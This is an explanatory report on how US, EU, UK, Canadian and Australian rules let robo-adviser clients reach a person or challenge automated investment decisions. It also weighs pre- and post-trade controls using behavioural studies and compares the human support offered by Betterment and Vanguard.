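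These requirements do not oblige a person to look at each trade. One commenter on the draft wanted firms to check every transaction against every client's circumstances, but the SEC declined to require this. It accepted that clients with similar aims may hold the same securities under one model, including a computerised one. The adviser still had to determine, on reasonable grounds, that its advice suited the client, and using a model "would not alter this obligation in any way".

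If the retired client were American, she could object that her new profile rested on an incomplete picture of her finances, but not merely that nobody had looked at her account before the sale. The SEC thought a firm was unlikely to meet the first condition if it collected a client's financial information but did not pass it to the manager. That would help her if the firm had her pension on file but the scoring software never received it. If the questionnaire did not ask about pensions, she would have to argue that the firm should have asked for more information.

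### Restrictions that an American client can impose

Under Rule 3a-4, a client can name securities, or types of securities, that the firm must not buy for her or must sell if it already holds them. She cannot use the rule to demand a purchase. An American in the retired client's position could therefore keep a particular bond fund out of her account, but could not make the firm buy her shares back under the rule.

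The draft rule required firms to manage each account according to the client's "instructions". The SEC replaced that word with "restrictions" because it decided that clients could receive individual treatment without being able to direct the manager. The rule therefore gives clients a limited power to restrict the software but no general right to override it.

Whether a restriction is reasonable depends on the facts. The firm can refuse one that clearly conflicts with the manager's strategy or the client's stated objective, or that would stop the programme from working as designed. It can also consider how specific the restriction is, how hard it would be to follow, how many others the client has imposed and how often the client changes them. It cannot refuse a restriction merely because it creates administrative work or might affect performance.

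These tests give clients of a typical robo-adviser less scope to exclude investments than clients whose managers pick individual shares. A request to exclude one company's shares is normally reasonable. But if the account holds only funds, the manager would have to monitor what each fund owns to honour that request, and the SEC thought that could be too burdensome. It also cited a programme that divided clients' money among four funds according to age, where the firm did not have to let clients exclude any of the funds. Many robo-advisers have a similar design, with a single fund for each type of asset.

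The restriction suggested earlier for the retired client, no sale above £10,000 without her consent, does not fit the American rule neatly, because the rule's examples concern what an account may hold rather than who approves a trade. A firm could reply that requiring prior consent is inconsistent with a discretionary service, although nothing stops it from offering the option.

A firm that considers a client's restriction unreasonable should tell her and let her restate it. If she won't change it, the firm can remove her from the programme without losing the safe harbour. She can therefore argue about how the firm will manage her account in future, but she risks having to move it.

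### Staff who can explain a decision

Under the eCFR text, the sponsor, usually the firm that runs the programme, must be reasonably available for consultation. So must the manager's personnel who know the client's account and how the firm runs it. The SEC first proposed that clients should be able to reach the people authorised to make investment decisions, but several commenters asked to be allowed to delegate. Under the final wording, the contact need not be the person mainly responsible for the account but must know enough to discuss and explain the decisions made.

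The obligation therefore requires an explanation from someone competent, but not human review. An adviser who understands the account would probably satisfy it even if they cannot alter the profile, while a support agent who can only read out the system's stored reason probably would not. The firm may require clients to go through the sponsor first, and the SEC allowed reasonable fees for consultations if the firm disclosed them.

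A service that offers clients only a chatbot is hard to reconcile with the word "personnel." When Citibank described these conditions in a 2017 newsletter, it noted that many robo-advisers lack human interaction. Annual contact is easier to automate because the SEC accepted an email with a questionnaire.

Some American firms have a legal reason to keep their staff from giving investment advice. Smaller advisers normally register with a state, but an "internet investment adviser" can register with the SEC if it advises its clients exclusively through an interactive website whose software generates the advice. In March 2024 the SEC tightened this exemption, which had previously let firms advise a few clients by other means. If an employee of such a firm reassessed a client's circumstances and recommended a different mix of investments, the firm could put its registration at risk. Clients who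 may want that kind of help have reason to check how a firm is registered before they join.

### Disclosure and the 2021 examinations

In guidance issued in February 2017, the SEC's staff suggested that robo-advisers tell clients that an algorithm manages their accounts, what it assumes, what its limits are and when the firm might override it, for instance by halting trading in a stressed market. Firms should also explain how much people are involved in overseeing individual accounts. The staff gave the example of a firm whose employees oversee the algorithm but may not monitor each account.

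That last disclosure helps a client mainly before she signs. A firm that has told her nobody monitors individual accounts has followed the staff's suggestion, and she can hardly claim later that it promised a person would notice the missing pension. The staff also asked firms to consider whether their questionnaires gather enough information and how they handle inconsistent answers, which is closer to what went wrong in her case.

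The SEC's examiners later used their Electronic Investment Advice Initiative to examine how advisers that provided automated services operated and how they met their legal duties to clients (Dechert, *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice*, 2021). The examinations included advisers that operate, recommend or sponsor discretionary programmes, the type of service Rule 3a-4 was written for (SEC, *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice*, 2021).

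Almost every adviser examined received a deficiency letter, in which examiners list the problems they expect a firm to correct. BCLP's *The SEC Declares “You All Fail”* (2021), a law firm's summary, groups the problems under compliance programmes, portfolio management and marketing. The portfolio management problems included advice that was not in the client's best interest. Many firms had no policies for checking whether their algorithms worked as intended or whether rebalancing happened as disclosed, according to CSS's *SEC Staff Issues Risk Alert on Robo-Advisers*. The examiners also found firms that claimed the protection of Rule 3a-4 without meeting all its conditions.

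If a firm has never checked whether its software rebalances as the brochure describes, its staff can tell a client who phones with a question only what the software was supposed to do. The finding that "almost every adviser" received a deficiency letter is not the failure rate for Rule 3a-4, because a letter can concern an advertisement or weak password protection as well as a bad portfolio. The findings are also five years old, and SEC examination staff noted that their alert had no legal force.

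Firms can still face serious consequences. In April 2023 the SEC settled with Betterment, a large American robo-adviser, over misleading statements about its automated tax-loss selling and coding errors that cost some clients tax benefits. Betterment agreed to pay $9 million to affected clients. The settlement provided redress for a software fault across many accounts without requiring any client to win an appeal over a particular trade.

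### American policy by 2026

In July 2023 the US SEC proposed a more ambitious rule. It would have made brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest when they used predictive data analytics, a term broad enough to cover many kinds of software that guide investors. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule could have protected clients from software that favours the firm, for example by steering cash into the firm's own bank, but it did not include a right to human review.

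In November 2025, the examiners published their priorities for the 2026 fiscal year, which include automated investment tools, AI and trading algorithms. They planned to check whether firms describe these tools accurately, whether the advice matches investors' profiles and whether firms supervise their use of AI. An examiner who tests a sample of profiles could find the missing pension and many similar omissions. However, the client cannot control when that happens, and examiners do not rule on her sale.

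### Suitability in the European Union

EU law is more explicit about who is responsible. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires a suitability assessment for both advice and portfolio management. Under Article 54(1) of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which supplements MiFID II, the investment firm remains responsible for that assessment when the service is wholly or partly automated, and its responsibility "shall not be reduced by the use of an electronic system". A firm that buys its scoring software therefore remains responsible to the client and cannot shift the blame to the supplier.

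Article 54 also requires the firm to have a reasonable basis for believing that a portfolio fits the retired client's objectives and that she can bear the financial risks. Where relevant, the firm must collect information on the source and extent of her regular income, her assets and her regular commitments. A pension is regular income, so if the firm's form recorded that her salary had ended but had no place for her pension, she would have a strong argument that the assessment was defective.

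She could also question the cost of the change. When a firm switches a client's investments, it must analyse the costs and benefits and be reasonably able to demonstrate that the benefits are greater. Selling £30,000 of shares to buy bonds appears to be a switch of this kind. Software can run the comparison, but a calculation based on the wrong risk profile will overstate the benefit of moving into bonds. A reviewer can examine the firm's analysis, although the article doesn't entitle the client to order a new one.

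The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the EU's national regulators. Under the version of its guidelines that has applied since October 2023, robo-advisers should tell clients exactly how far people are involved, and "if and how" clients can ask for human interaction. Because of the "if", a firm can comply by telling clients plainly that they cannot speak to anyone, so an EU client may have less access to a person than an American whose firm relies on Rule 3a-4.

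ESMA's May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services takes the same approach. Management bodies remain responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, and firms must still act in clients' best interests. ESMA warned about over-reliance on AI, opaque systems and biased or poor-quality data, and called on firms to test and monitor tools that affect suitability. In March 2025, it cautioned retail investors against relying on public AI tools for investment decisions.

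An EU client who wants a named human to reconsider one decision must rely on the GDPR or her contract. MiFID II is more useful for challenging the merits of the decision, because the firm must show that it gathered the right facts and drew a reasonable conclusion from them.

### The UK's Consumer Duty

Britain kept the MiFID suitability requirements after leaving the EU, and the FCA has long applied them to robo-advisers. In 2018 it published a review that included seven firms offering automated discretionary management online. Many did not properly evaluate clients' knowledge and experience, objectives or capacity for loss. The retired client's problem is a failure to evaluate capacity for loss, which was happening well before firms began to experiment with AI agents.

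The Consumer Duty, in force for most products since July 2023, adds a broader obligation to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. One of its four outcomes, consumer support, requires firms to meet customers' needs without putting unreasonable barriers in their way. According to Grant Thornton's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*, a firm should identify the type and level of support customers need or can reasonably expect, provide it, and be able to show that it led to good outcomes. The consultancy accepts that AI can give immediate support but thinks complex or sensitive issues still need human involvement.

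A digital-only robo-adviser can satisfy the Duty without giving every client a portfolio manager to call. If a client wants to know when her statement will arrive, a chatbot at midnight may serve her better than a call centre the next morning. Relying on the chatbot is harder to defend when she says the system has misread her retirement income and it keeps sending her back to the same form. Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* identifies a particular risk where automation removes human support from vulnerable customers, who may need a more tailored response.

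The support outcome therefore gives the retired client a good argument that someone must deal with her objection properly. It helps her less if a competent employee listens, checks the file and declines to change anything. She cannot sue for breach of the Duty itself, but a private investor can sue if a breach of the FCA's suitability rules causes her loss. She can also complain, and Mondaq's *The FCA's AI Update* notes that the regulator counts the Financial Ombudsman Service as a route to redress when a firm's AI breaches FCA rules.

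### The FCA's examples of October 2026

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had recommended practical guidance by the end of the year, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The publication contains 20 short case studies and covers AI that firms build, buy, find embedded in other systems or give to staff to support their decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

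The examples illustrate how the FCA thinks firms can meet existing rules. They create no new requirements, so a client cannot use one to demand a human review, but they may be useful evidence of what a well-run firm would have done. The examples concern AI, and the software that sold the retired client's shares may be too simple to count as AI. The suitability rules and the Consumer Duty apply to that software either way.

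The FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful, and National Law Review lists such oversight among the good practices, in contrast to a box-ticking exercise. The regulator also warned that firms can rely too heavily on manual checks, which give false comfort while faults in the model or its governance remain, Lewis Silkin reports. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) concludes that a firm that depends on people to stop bad outcomes should consider whether to change the model or its use of the model.

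That advice suits the pension error. If the firm had someone approve every large sale but the questionnaire still ignored pensions, the reviewer would see a client with a low risk score and a trade that matched it, and would approve. Adding a pension question would prevent the mistake for every client who retires. A reviewer could then focus on cases the form cannot capture, such as a pension that starts in two years.

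Firms that the FCA considers safe also have clearly defined escalation triggers, the conditions under which a system must pass a matter to a person, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In one case study reported by The Paypers, a firm's chatbot used a live list of signs of vulnerability to flag customers who might need a human adviser. A robo-adviser could likewise flag a client who says "I have retired". But the case study concerns access to support and does not establish that the adviser could reverse a trade.

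The passage closest to a right of appeal is a criticism of some firms for deploying AI tools before settling who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, there was "no clear route for escalating issues or challenging decisions", according to National Law Review's summary. The criticism appears under governance, beside points about approving and testing AI, so it probably refers mainly to challenges by the firm's own staff rather than by customers. A clear route would still help clients indirectly, because an employee who agreed with a client would have somewhere to take the problem.

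According to Mondaq, the FCA expects control functions such as compliance, risk and internal audit to have the expertise to challenge AI and the authority to intervene where appropriate. A compliance officer who can stop a firm's rebalancing software may protect thousands of clients at once.

Systems with more autonomy will face closer attention. The FCA expects firms to settle accountability, escalation routes and compliance controls before they deploy such systems, and encourages them to keep an inventory of their AI agents. According to Freshfields (2026), the Mills Review similarly treats clear permissions, monitoring, audit trails and escalation as conditions for any use of AI in regulated businesses. On 24 November 2026 the FCA followed its examples with a statement on agentic AI, warning firms to communicate transparently (O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in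 AI expectations*).

None of this creates a new British regime for AI. The FCA told Parliament in October 2026 that it was not asking for new powers, Legal 500 reports, and it plans to revise its examples as the technology changes. LawFuel expects supervisors to examine firms' use of AI more closely and advises firms to be ready to show that they meet the FCA's expectations. For a robo-adviser, good evidence would include records of clients' objections and how staff responded.

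### Canada and Australia

Canada involves a qualified person more closely in each client's assessment. In September 2015, the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA), the umbrella body of the provincial regulators, published Staff Notice 31-342, which explained how portfolio managers could offer their services online. The ordinary rules applied in full, and the services then on offer combined a website with registered advising representatives, who are licensed to manage clients' portfolios. A representative had to review the client's questionnaire answers, decide whether they were enough to judge suitability and contact the client if they raised doubts, but did not have to speak to every client. Under this arrangement, someone would be more likely to ask the retired client about her pension before the sale, provided the representative reviewed the change in her profile as carefully as a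 new application. A CSA notice of December 2024 applies existing securities law to AI systems and stresses oversight and the ability to explain their results. Neither notice gives the client a formal appeal.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) set out its approach to digital advice in Regulatory Guide 255, first published in August 2016. A licensed firm should have people who understand the technology and algorithms behind the advice, and people qualified to review the advice clients receive. ASIC expects firms to test their algorithms, check samples of advice and suspend the service if they find an error that could cause loss. People review the samples, but the firm chooses them, so the retired client's file might never be checked. To challenge a decision herself, she would use the firm's complaints process. The guide covers advice and does not settle every question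 about a discretionary mandate.

### Access, appeal and consequences compared

The table covers investment rules, with data protection rights noted where they fill a gap. Clients in all five places can also complain.

| Place | Who must be reachable | Can the client appeal one decision? | What happens if the firm fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Knowledgeable staff, if the firm relies on Rule 3a-4 | No. She can impose reasonable restrictions on future management | The firm may lose the safe harbour. The SEC can require corrections or bring a case |
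| European Union | Nobody in particular. The firm should tell clients if and how they can ask for a person | Not under MiFID II. The GDPR may give a right to human intervention | The national regulator can impose penalties. Claims for loss depend largely on national law |
| United Kingdom | Support that meets customers' needs, which may have to include a person | Not under the FCA's rules. Article 22C may give a right to human intervention | The FCA can act against the firm. The client can complain, or sue over a breach of the suitability rules that caused her loss |
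| Canada | A registered adviser must contact the client if her answers leave doubts about suitability | No general right. Quebec's privacy law lets her put her case to someone able to review the decision | The provincial regulator can restrict or suspend the firm's registration |
| Australia | No named contact for each client. The firm needs people qualified to review its advice | No. The firm chooses which advice to sample | ASIC can restrict, suspend or cancel the licence. The client can seek compensation through the complaints system |

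## Choosing which automated actions a client can block, change or send for review

Investment rules seldom specify who must approve a trade, so firms can largely decide how much control their clients keep. If the retired client's firm had told her about the sale a week in advance, she could have mentioned her pension while she still held the shares.

Before a trade, a firm can let clients set standing restrictions, approve each trade, veto a trade during a notice period, or pause the account. After a trade, it can offer a review on request or automatically send every action above a certain size to a human reviewer. Many clients won't respond, so the firm must decide what happens under each control when they don't.

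### Controls before a trade

A client can set standing restrictions that exclude a type of investment, limit the size of a sale or keep a minimum amount in cash, and the software checks them before every order. Unless she gives other instructions, only trades that would break a restriction have to wait. Restrictions only protect her against problems she foresees. A rule requiring her consent for sales above £10,000 would have covered the £30,000 sale, but not three sales of £9,900 on successive days, so the limit should apply to total sales over a period such as 30 days. Restrictions also go out of date. A client who forbids the sale of a fund in 2026 may have forgotten the restriction by 2031, when the fund could make up half her portfolio.

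When a client must approve each trade, the software prepares an order and waits for her to agree, so a trade is delayed indefinitely if she never replies. She may also develop approval fatigue, which means she receives so many requests that she agrees without reading them. A service that rebalances eight funds every month could send dozens of requests a year, making an important one hard to notice. The service can reduce this problem by grouping orders into a single request or by asking only about unusual trades.

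With a notice period, the firm tells the client what it plans to do and trades on a stated date unless she vetoes it, so her silence allows the trade instead of blocking it. The delay is fixed, so what it might cost can be estimated. If shares have a volatility of 15% a year, a typical one-week move is about 15% ÷ √52, or 2.1%. On £30,000 of shares that is roughly £620, which the client is about as likely to gain as to lose. The delay matters more if she needs the money soon, because she may not be able to wait for a fall to reverse.

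Notifying a client doesn't work if she is on holiday, the email goes to her spam folder, or the message gives the trade but not the facts behind it. A veto, like an override, has to suspend the new target as well as the order.

A pause stops all automated trading on the account until someone lifts it. It suits a client who knows something is wrong but doesn't yet know what. During the pause, her portfolio drifts from its target mix. If a client with 60% in shares pauses her account and shares rise by half while bonds stay flat, she ends up with 69% in shares and more risk than she agreed to. If shares instead fall by 30%, her share weight drops to 51% and the software can't buy more at the lower price. A pause should have an end date, and the firm should contact her before then so that the software doesn't make every postponed trade at once. The pause should also exempt any sale she has requested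 to raise cash.

### Controls after a trade

A review on request doesn't delay the trade. If the client says nothing, the decision stands, so the control protects only clients who notice a problem and know they can ask for a review. Even a client who objects promptly is exposed to price changes until the firm decides.

In automatic review, a person looks at every case that meets a trigger set by the firm, whether or not the client asks. Triggers might include a change of more than 15 percentage points in the share target or trades worth more than 20% of the account within 30 days. The firm can hold the trade until the review is complete or let it go ahead and check it the next day. Holding it makes more sense for a large taxable sale, because buying the shares back may not undo the tax.

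The trigger for review determines the workload. Suppose a firm has 10,000 clients, and each year its system moves the share target of 120 of them by more than 15 percentage points. Reviewing those cases takes 60 hours at half an hour each. If a five-point trigger catches 600 cases, reviewing them takes 300 hours, most of it spent on decisions that were right. The firm should also let the reviewer contact the client, because the record may be incomplete.

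### The effect of silence

Requiring clients to approve each trade may produce very different results from notifying them and letting them object, even though their power to refuse can be the same. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) tested this in an experiment with British adults recruited online. The researchers randomly assigned 1,000 people to three groups, and 742 went on to manage a notional £50 for ten weeks. One group had no robo-adviser, and another received weekly advice but had to carry it out themselves. For the third, the software invested the money automatically, but participants could override it. The researchers paid 100 randomly chosen participants the final value of their portfolios.

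The software based its advice on each person's choice among five lotteries, which measured how much risk they would accept. A cash-like asset lost 10% a week to mimic inflation and discourage people from doing nothing. The other assets paid more on average but were much riskier. Anyone in the first two groups who did nothing kept their existing holdings, which were all in the cash-like asset at the start.

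By week ten, 38.65% of people without a robo-adviser held only the cash-like asset, compared with 25.21% of those who received advice and 0.41% of those whose software acted automatically. Software that acted by default also brought portfolios closer to the best mix for each person's risk tolerance. The researchers valued the improvement over having no robo-adviser at almost £7.50 per person, a large gain on £50.

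The 0.41% figure overstates how many people took substantial risks. From week four, the software kept 93% of the most cautious participants' money in the cash-like asset, and the remaining 7% was enough for them to count as invested. The software had the odds for every asset and its advice was optimal by design, so overriding it could hardly improve the result. The retired client's software, by contrast, had incomplete information about her income. If a service treats silence as consent, it will carry out mistaken decisions for inattentive clients as reliably as good ones.

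People still checked their accounts when action was automatic. In the final week, 55.79% of the automatic group visited the platform, compared with 42.44% of those who only received advice. About two-thirds of the automatic group's engagement was to check or confirm the allocation, and the rest was to change it. A firm can therefore trade by default and still expect some clients to use a veto.

### Clients who can accept or ignore advice

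The effect of a robo-adviser is harder to isolate in real accounts because clients choose whether to sign up. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a tool that an Indian brokerage offered its customers. CFA Institute (2019) describes it as an optimiser for portfolios of Indian shares that looked for the best trade-off between return and risk within set limits. The tool made trades easier to place, but the investor made the final choice.

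The benefits depended on how customers had invested before. Those with few holdings bought more stocks, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Customers who were already well diversified ended up with fewer stocks. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) interprets the Indian results as showing no comparable benefit for them. People who adopted the tool tended to be more active investors with larger accounts. In slides on the study, D'Acunto and colleagues report that using the tool increased investors' demand for human advice, so automating a service may not reduce the number of clients who want to talk to someone.

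Bianchi and Brière's own study comes closer to a test of approval before trading. They followed clients of a robo-adviser that a large French asset manager introduced into employee savings plans in August 2017. Once a client had accepted an initial portfolio, the service emailed her whenever her holdings moved too far from target, and traded only if she logged in and agreed. By November 2018, 14,635 people had subscribed, and the researchers had records of their accounts up to June 2021. Brière works for Amundi, whose savings-plan business supplied the data.

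Subscribers received an email alert in 8.6% of months, or about one a year, and rebalanced after 44% of these alerts. That rate is low if the firm considers every trade necessary, and approval fatigue is unlikely to be the reason when alerts are so infrequent. Even so, the alerts raised the chance of rebalancing by 29 percentage points, against a baseline of 10% among people who had begun to sign up and then declined. When subscribers did rebalance, they followed the software's proposal about 85% of the time.

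The researchers also calculated that subscribers would have earned 12.85% over the whole period if the service had made every proposed trade immediately, compared with the 12.61% they earned while keeping the final say. The average annual cost of keeping control was small, though the paper gives it as 0.025% in one place and 0.054% in another.

Subscribers' results varied widely around the average. One in twenty would have earned at least 2.9% a year more under full automation, while another one in twenty would have earned at least 1.3% a year less. Age, sex and wealth explained little of this variation, so a firm couldn't easily identify in advance the clients who would be better off without a choice. The returns also cover only a few years, and some clients who ignored an alert may have been lucky.

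### Falling markets

Clients are most likely to misuse control when prices fall. In the French study, subscribers rebalanced after only 22.5% of alerts during the market falls of late 2018 and early 2020, compared with 48% at other times. Returning to target after shares fall normally means buying more of them, which is uncomfortable to approve. Clients can therefore harm themselves by not answering a request as well as by selling in a panic.

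A client can also leave the service. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues studied this choice in *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), using data on about 55,000 clients of Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services in the United States between 2014 and 2018. An algorithm ran the portfolios, while human advisers explained the plan and helped with matters such as estate planning. The firm assigned advisers according to their workload and availability, so chance largely determined which adviser a client got. The researchers compared clients whose advisers had kept many of their other clients with clients whose advisers had lost more.

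About 0.37% of low-retention advisers' clients left after a month in which the market rose, and 0.51% left after a month in which it fell. For high-retention advisers, the figures were 0.28% and 0.30%. Over three years, 90.6% of high-retention advisers' clients stayed with the service, compared with 86.8% of low-retention advisers' clients. Clients who had used the service for longer reacted less to falls with either type of adviser.

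The advisers had almost no influence on what clients held, so the study is about reassurance and cannot show whether overrides help. Staying is in the interest of Vanguard, where Greig works, but not always in the client's. Even so, a person who can explain a proposed trade may be useful when markets fall, especially to new clients. A firm could offer a call whenever a client asks to sell everything, and still carry out the sale if the client confirms it.

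### Small adjustments

People may be more willing to use software if they can change its output a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by asking participants to forecast American high school students' percentile ranks on a standardised maths test. Participants earned more for accurate forecasts and could use a statistical model, which they were told was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

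In the first experiment, with 288 participants in a laboratory, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. That rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the adjustment. The model was chosen by 47% of those who couldn't change its forecasts, 71% of those who could move a forecast by 10 or 5 points, and 68% of those who could move it by only 2.

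A third experiment, with 818 people, tested how the freedom to adjust a model's forecasts affected accuracy. In the second round, participants who made limited adjustments were wrong by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the model alone. People who could adjust freely were wrong by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgement by 24.5. Participants had chosen their method, but the options they were offered were assigned at random, and people offered limited adjustment also forecast better than people offered free adjustment.

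An investment firm could copy this by letting a client set her share weight up to five percentage points above or below the target. She would gain some control and could do little damage. But the adjustment would be far too small to correct the retired client's profile. She could raise her 30% target only to 35%, and the software would still sell £25,000 of her shares. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that larger adjustments may improve accuracy when a person has important information that the algorithm lacks.

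It is also uncertain how far their results apply to investing. Lambrecht and colleagues note that people in one financial experiment were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human, while another experiment found no strong preference. In their own study, about 80% of people signed up for the ten weeks whether or not they were promised a robo-adviser.

### When a client knows better than the software

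Critics of overrides argue that people can't tell when an algorithm is wrong. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* points out that anyone who could systematically predict an algorithm's mistakes could use that knowledge to improve it. The argument is convincing for market forecasts. A client who blocks a share purchase because she expects prices to keep falling probably knows nothing that isn't already reflected in the price.

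It is much weaker for facts about the client herself. She knows she has a pension, and even a form that asked about pensions could not cover every divorce, inheritance or promise to help a child buy a house. According to the literature review in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people distrust algorithms partly because they think algorithms fail to consider individual circumstances, and the retired client would be correct to think this.

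Supporters of client control also say it keeps people interested and teaches them about investing. TSE Reflect's *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), a summary of Bianchi and Brière's work from the Toulouse School of Economics, recommends combining automation with human oversight for that reason. The French subscribers logged in about 0.3 more times a month, from an average of one. But Bianchi and Brière couldn't measure whether the subscribers' financial skills improved in the long run.

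None of the four investment studies randomly assigned clients the power to override. The French study's comparison with full automation is a calculation. Only Dietvorst and colleagues varied control experimentally, and their task was very different from investing. All the behaviour studied dates from July 2022 or earlier, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A client who can now ask a language model about a proposed trade might notice a missing pension sooner, or she might find persuasive reasons to sell after prices fall.

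On this evidence, firms should give clients most control over decisions that depend on their personal circumstances and less over the timing of ordinary trades. On the veto screen, the firm can ask the client whether its information about her is wrong or she just disagrees with the trade. If she says her recorded income is wrong, the firm should send her profile for human review. If she thinks shares are about to rise, it can treat her veto as a client override and explain that she is responsible for the result.

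### Controls for six types of action

The table applies that approach. The time limits are starting points that a firm would adjust to its clients and staff.

| Action | Before the firm acts | If the client says nothing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New risk profile | The client confirms the facts behind the score | The old profile stays for up to 20 working days while staff try to reach her, then a person decides | Review on request |
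| Large change of allocation | Five working days' notice with a veto, plus automatic review above a threshold | The trade goes ahead if the reviewer approves it | Review on request |
| Routine rebalancing | Standing restrictions and the option of a pause | The software trades | Notice of the trade, with review on request |
| Tax-loss sale | One consent to the service, with a list of holdings elsewhere | The software trades within that consent | Review on request, ideally before the client files her tax return |
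| Change of model for all clients | Notice to everyone in the band, with a chance to delay, change band or leave | The software trades on the stated date | Review of the client's own profile |
| Emergency halt | The firm stops trading at once, with no client veto | The halt continues until a named person lifts it | Automatic review of the halt and of any client orders it blocked |

A new risk profile justifies requiring the client to respond because it depends on facts she knows best and affects every later trade. Risk profiles also change rarely, so these requests won't become routine. The limit of 20 working days exists because an unanswered message could otherwise leave a client in a portfolio that is too risky for her. If she has said she needs the money within months, staff should contact her much sooner.

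For a large change of allocation, notice lets an attentive client correct the firm, and automatic review protects a client who never opens the email. A week's delay is a small drawback when a new profile is the reason for a large trade, but a week would be too long if the client had borrowed against the portfolio and the lender could force a sale in the meantime.

Routine rebalancing needs less client involvement. The client has already agreed to the target, she seldom has useful information about a £6,000 correction, and the French results suggest that many requests for approval would go unanswered, particularly in a falling market. The average cost of waiting was small in that study, so it is reasonable to let clients choose to approve each trade, but approval shouldn't be required by default.

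Tax-loss sales are more urgent because the price may recover before the client replies, erasing the loss she could have claimed. Requiring her to approve each sale would therefore defeat much of the purpose. Purchases at other firms can also spoil the tax benefit, so the firm can ask about them when the client joins and again each year, and let her exclude any fund she buys elsewhere.

When the committee changes a model, a human review for each client would achieve little, because the decision wasn't about any individual client. But if thousands of clients could keep the old mix indefinitely, the firm would have to manage portfolios that its committee no longer supported. Letting clients delay the change for a month gives them time to move to another band or another firm. The firm may lose some of the benefit of trading for everyone together, so it should set a single later date for all clients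 who delay.

An emergency halt has to work immediately, without waiting for clients to agree. If software begins to send duplicate orders, for instance, a delay could multiply the damage. A halt that lasts too long can prevent clients from getting at their money, so the firm needs a named person who can lift it and staff who can place urgent sales by hand.

Under these controls, the retired client would have had three chances to prevent her sale. When she recorded her retirement, the service would have shown her the facts it was about to use, including an income of zero. If she had confirmed them without noticing the error, the firm would have written on Monday 2 March to say that it planned to sell £30,000 of her shares on Monday 9 March. She objected on Wednesday 4 March, and a veto that day would have stopped the sale and held her target at 60% while someone reassessed her profile. If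 the notice period had been only two days, it might already have ended by then.

If she had missed the email, the sale would still have triggered an automatic review because it was worth 30% of her account. A reviewer who saw a newly retired client with no recorded income would have had good reason to call her. If the lower profile had turned out to be right, waiting a week would typically have left her about £620 better or worse off.

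## How a client asks for a review, and what the firm must do on receipt

The retired client had no chance to veto the sale, so on 4 March she has to ask her firm to reconsider a trade it has already made. Whether her request reaches someone who can change her portfolio depends partly on which service she chose, because the cheapest ones may not let clients speak to anyone with that power.

### What two large American services offer

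Betterment and Vanguard each run a fully automated service and a more expensive one with human advisers. At Betterment, which managed about $65 billion in November 2025, clients on the automated Digital plan contact support by email or through the website. In its brochure of 27 February, Betterment (2026) describes this support as educational or for "selected account maintenance only". The staff who oversee the algorithms generally don't deal with Digital clients or monitor individual accounts. Betterment also warns that clients may be unable to speak to a person when markets are unusually volatile or falling. It no longer sells advice packages to Digital clients, according to NerdWallet's *Betterment Review 2026* (2026).

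A client with at least $100,000 invested can choose the Premium plan, which costs 0.65% a year, or $650 on $100,000. Under Betterment's *Premium Services Terms & Conditions* (2025), she can book any number of phone or video calls with financial consultants, who can change her goals, allocation and portfolio strategy, turn automated features on or off, and set a yearly target for realised gains. They also advise on pensions, so a consultant might well notice the retired client's missing income. But she has to arrange the call herself, and Betterment accepts no liability for market gains she misses between the conversation and the change. A client with just over $100,000 could also drop below the threshold when markets fall, though Betterment can waive it.

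Vanguard gives its advisers less power. Vanguard (2024) told clients in its September brochure that its automated service, Digital Advisor, includes no consultations, and NerdWallet's *Vanguard Digital Advisor Review 2026* (2026) found the same two years later. Personal Advisor clients can book an adviser to help them change their profile and other inputs, but Vanguard's algorithms still make the trading decisions. That might be enough for the retired client, because her problem is a missing input. It would do little for a client who thought the software had drawn the wrong conclusion from correct inputs.

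Some inputs are also hard to undo. When a Vanguard client confirms that she has retired, the service removes her earlier income and spending from its forecasts. If she goes back to work, she can return to her old status only by removing her accounts from the service and re-enrolling them.

The table shows Vanguard's minimums and adviser access as of September 2024. The fees come from Vanguard's *Building on our low cost investor first legacy* (August 2026). They are the rates before Vanguard deducts what it earns from the funds in the account.

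| Service | Minimum | Yearly fee | Access to an adviser | What the adviser can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betterment Digital | $10 deposit | $5 a month or 0.25%, depending mainly on the balance | No | Not applicable |
| Betterment Premium | $100,000 | 0.65%, with a discount above $1 million | Yes, by phone or video | Goals, allocation, strategy and automated features |
| Vanguard Digital Advisor | $100 | 0.20% to 0.25% | No | Not applicable |
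| Vanguard Personal Advisor | $50,000 | 0.35% to 0.40% | Yes, by appointment | The client's inputs, but not the trades |

In their terms on support, consultations and account monitoring, neither firm promises that a person will reconsider a single decision on request. Betterment's terms on errors come closest. If a software malfunction or other error causes a loss, the firm promises to review and fix the problem and, if appropriate, to compensate the client for losses above $10. Its staff also do focused reviews of accounts after certain activity, but the client doesn't control what triggers them. The retired client would have trouble relying on the error terms because her software did what its designers intended. Betterment also warns clients that its website doesn't ask about every part of their finances.

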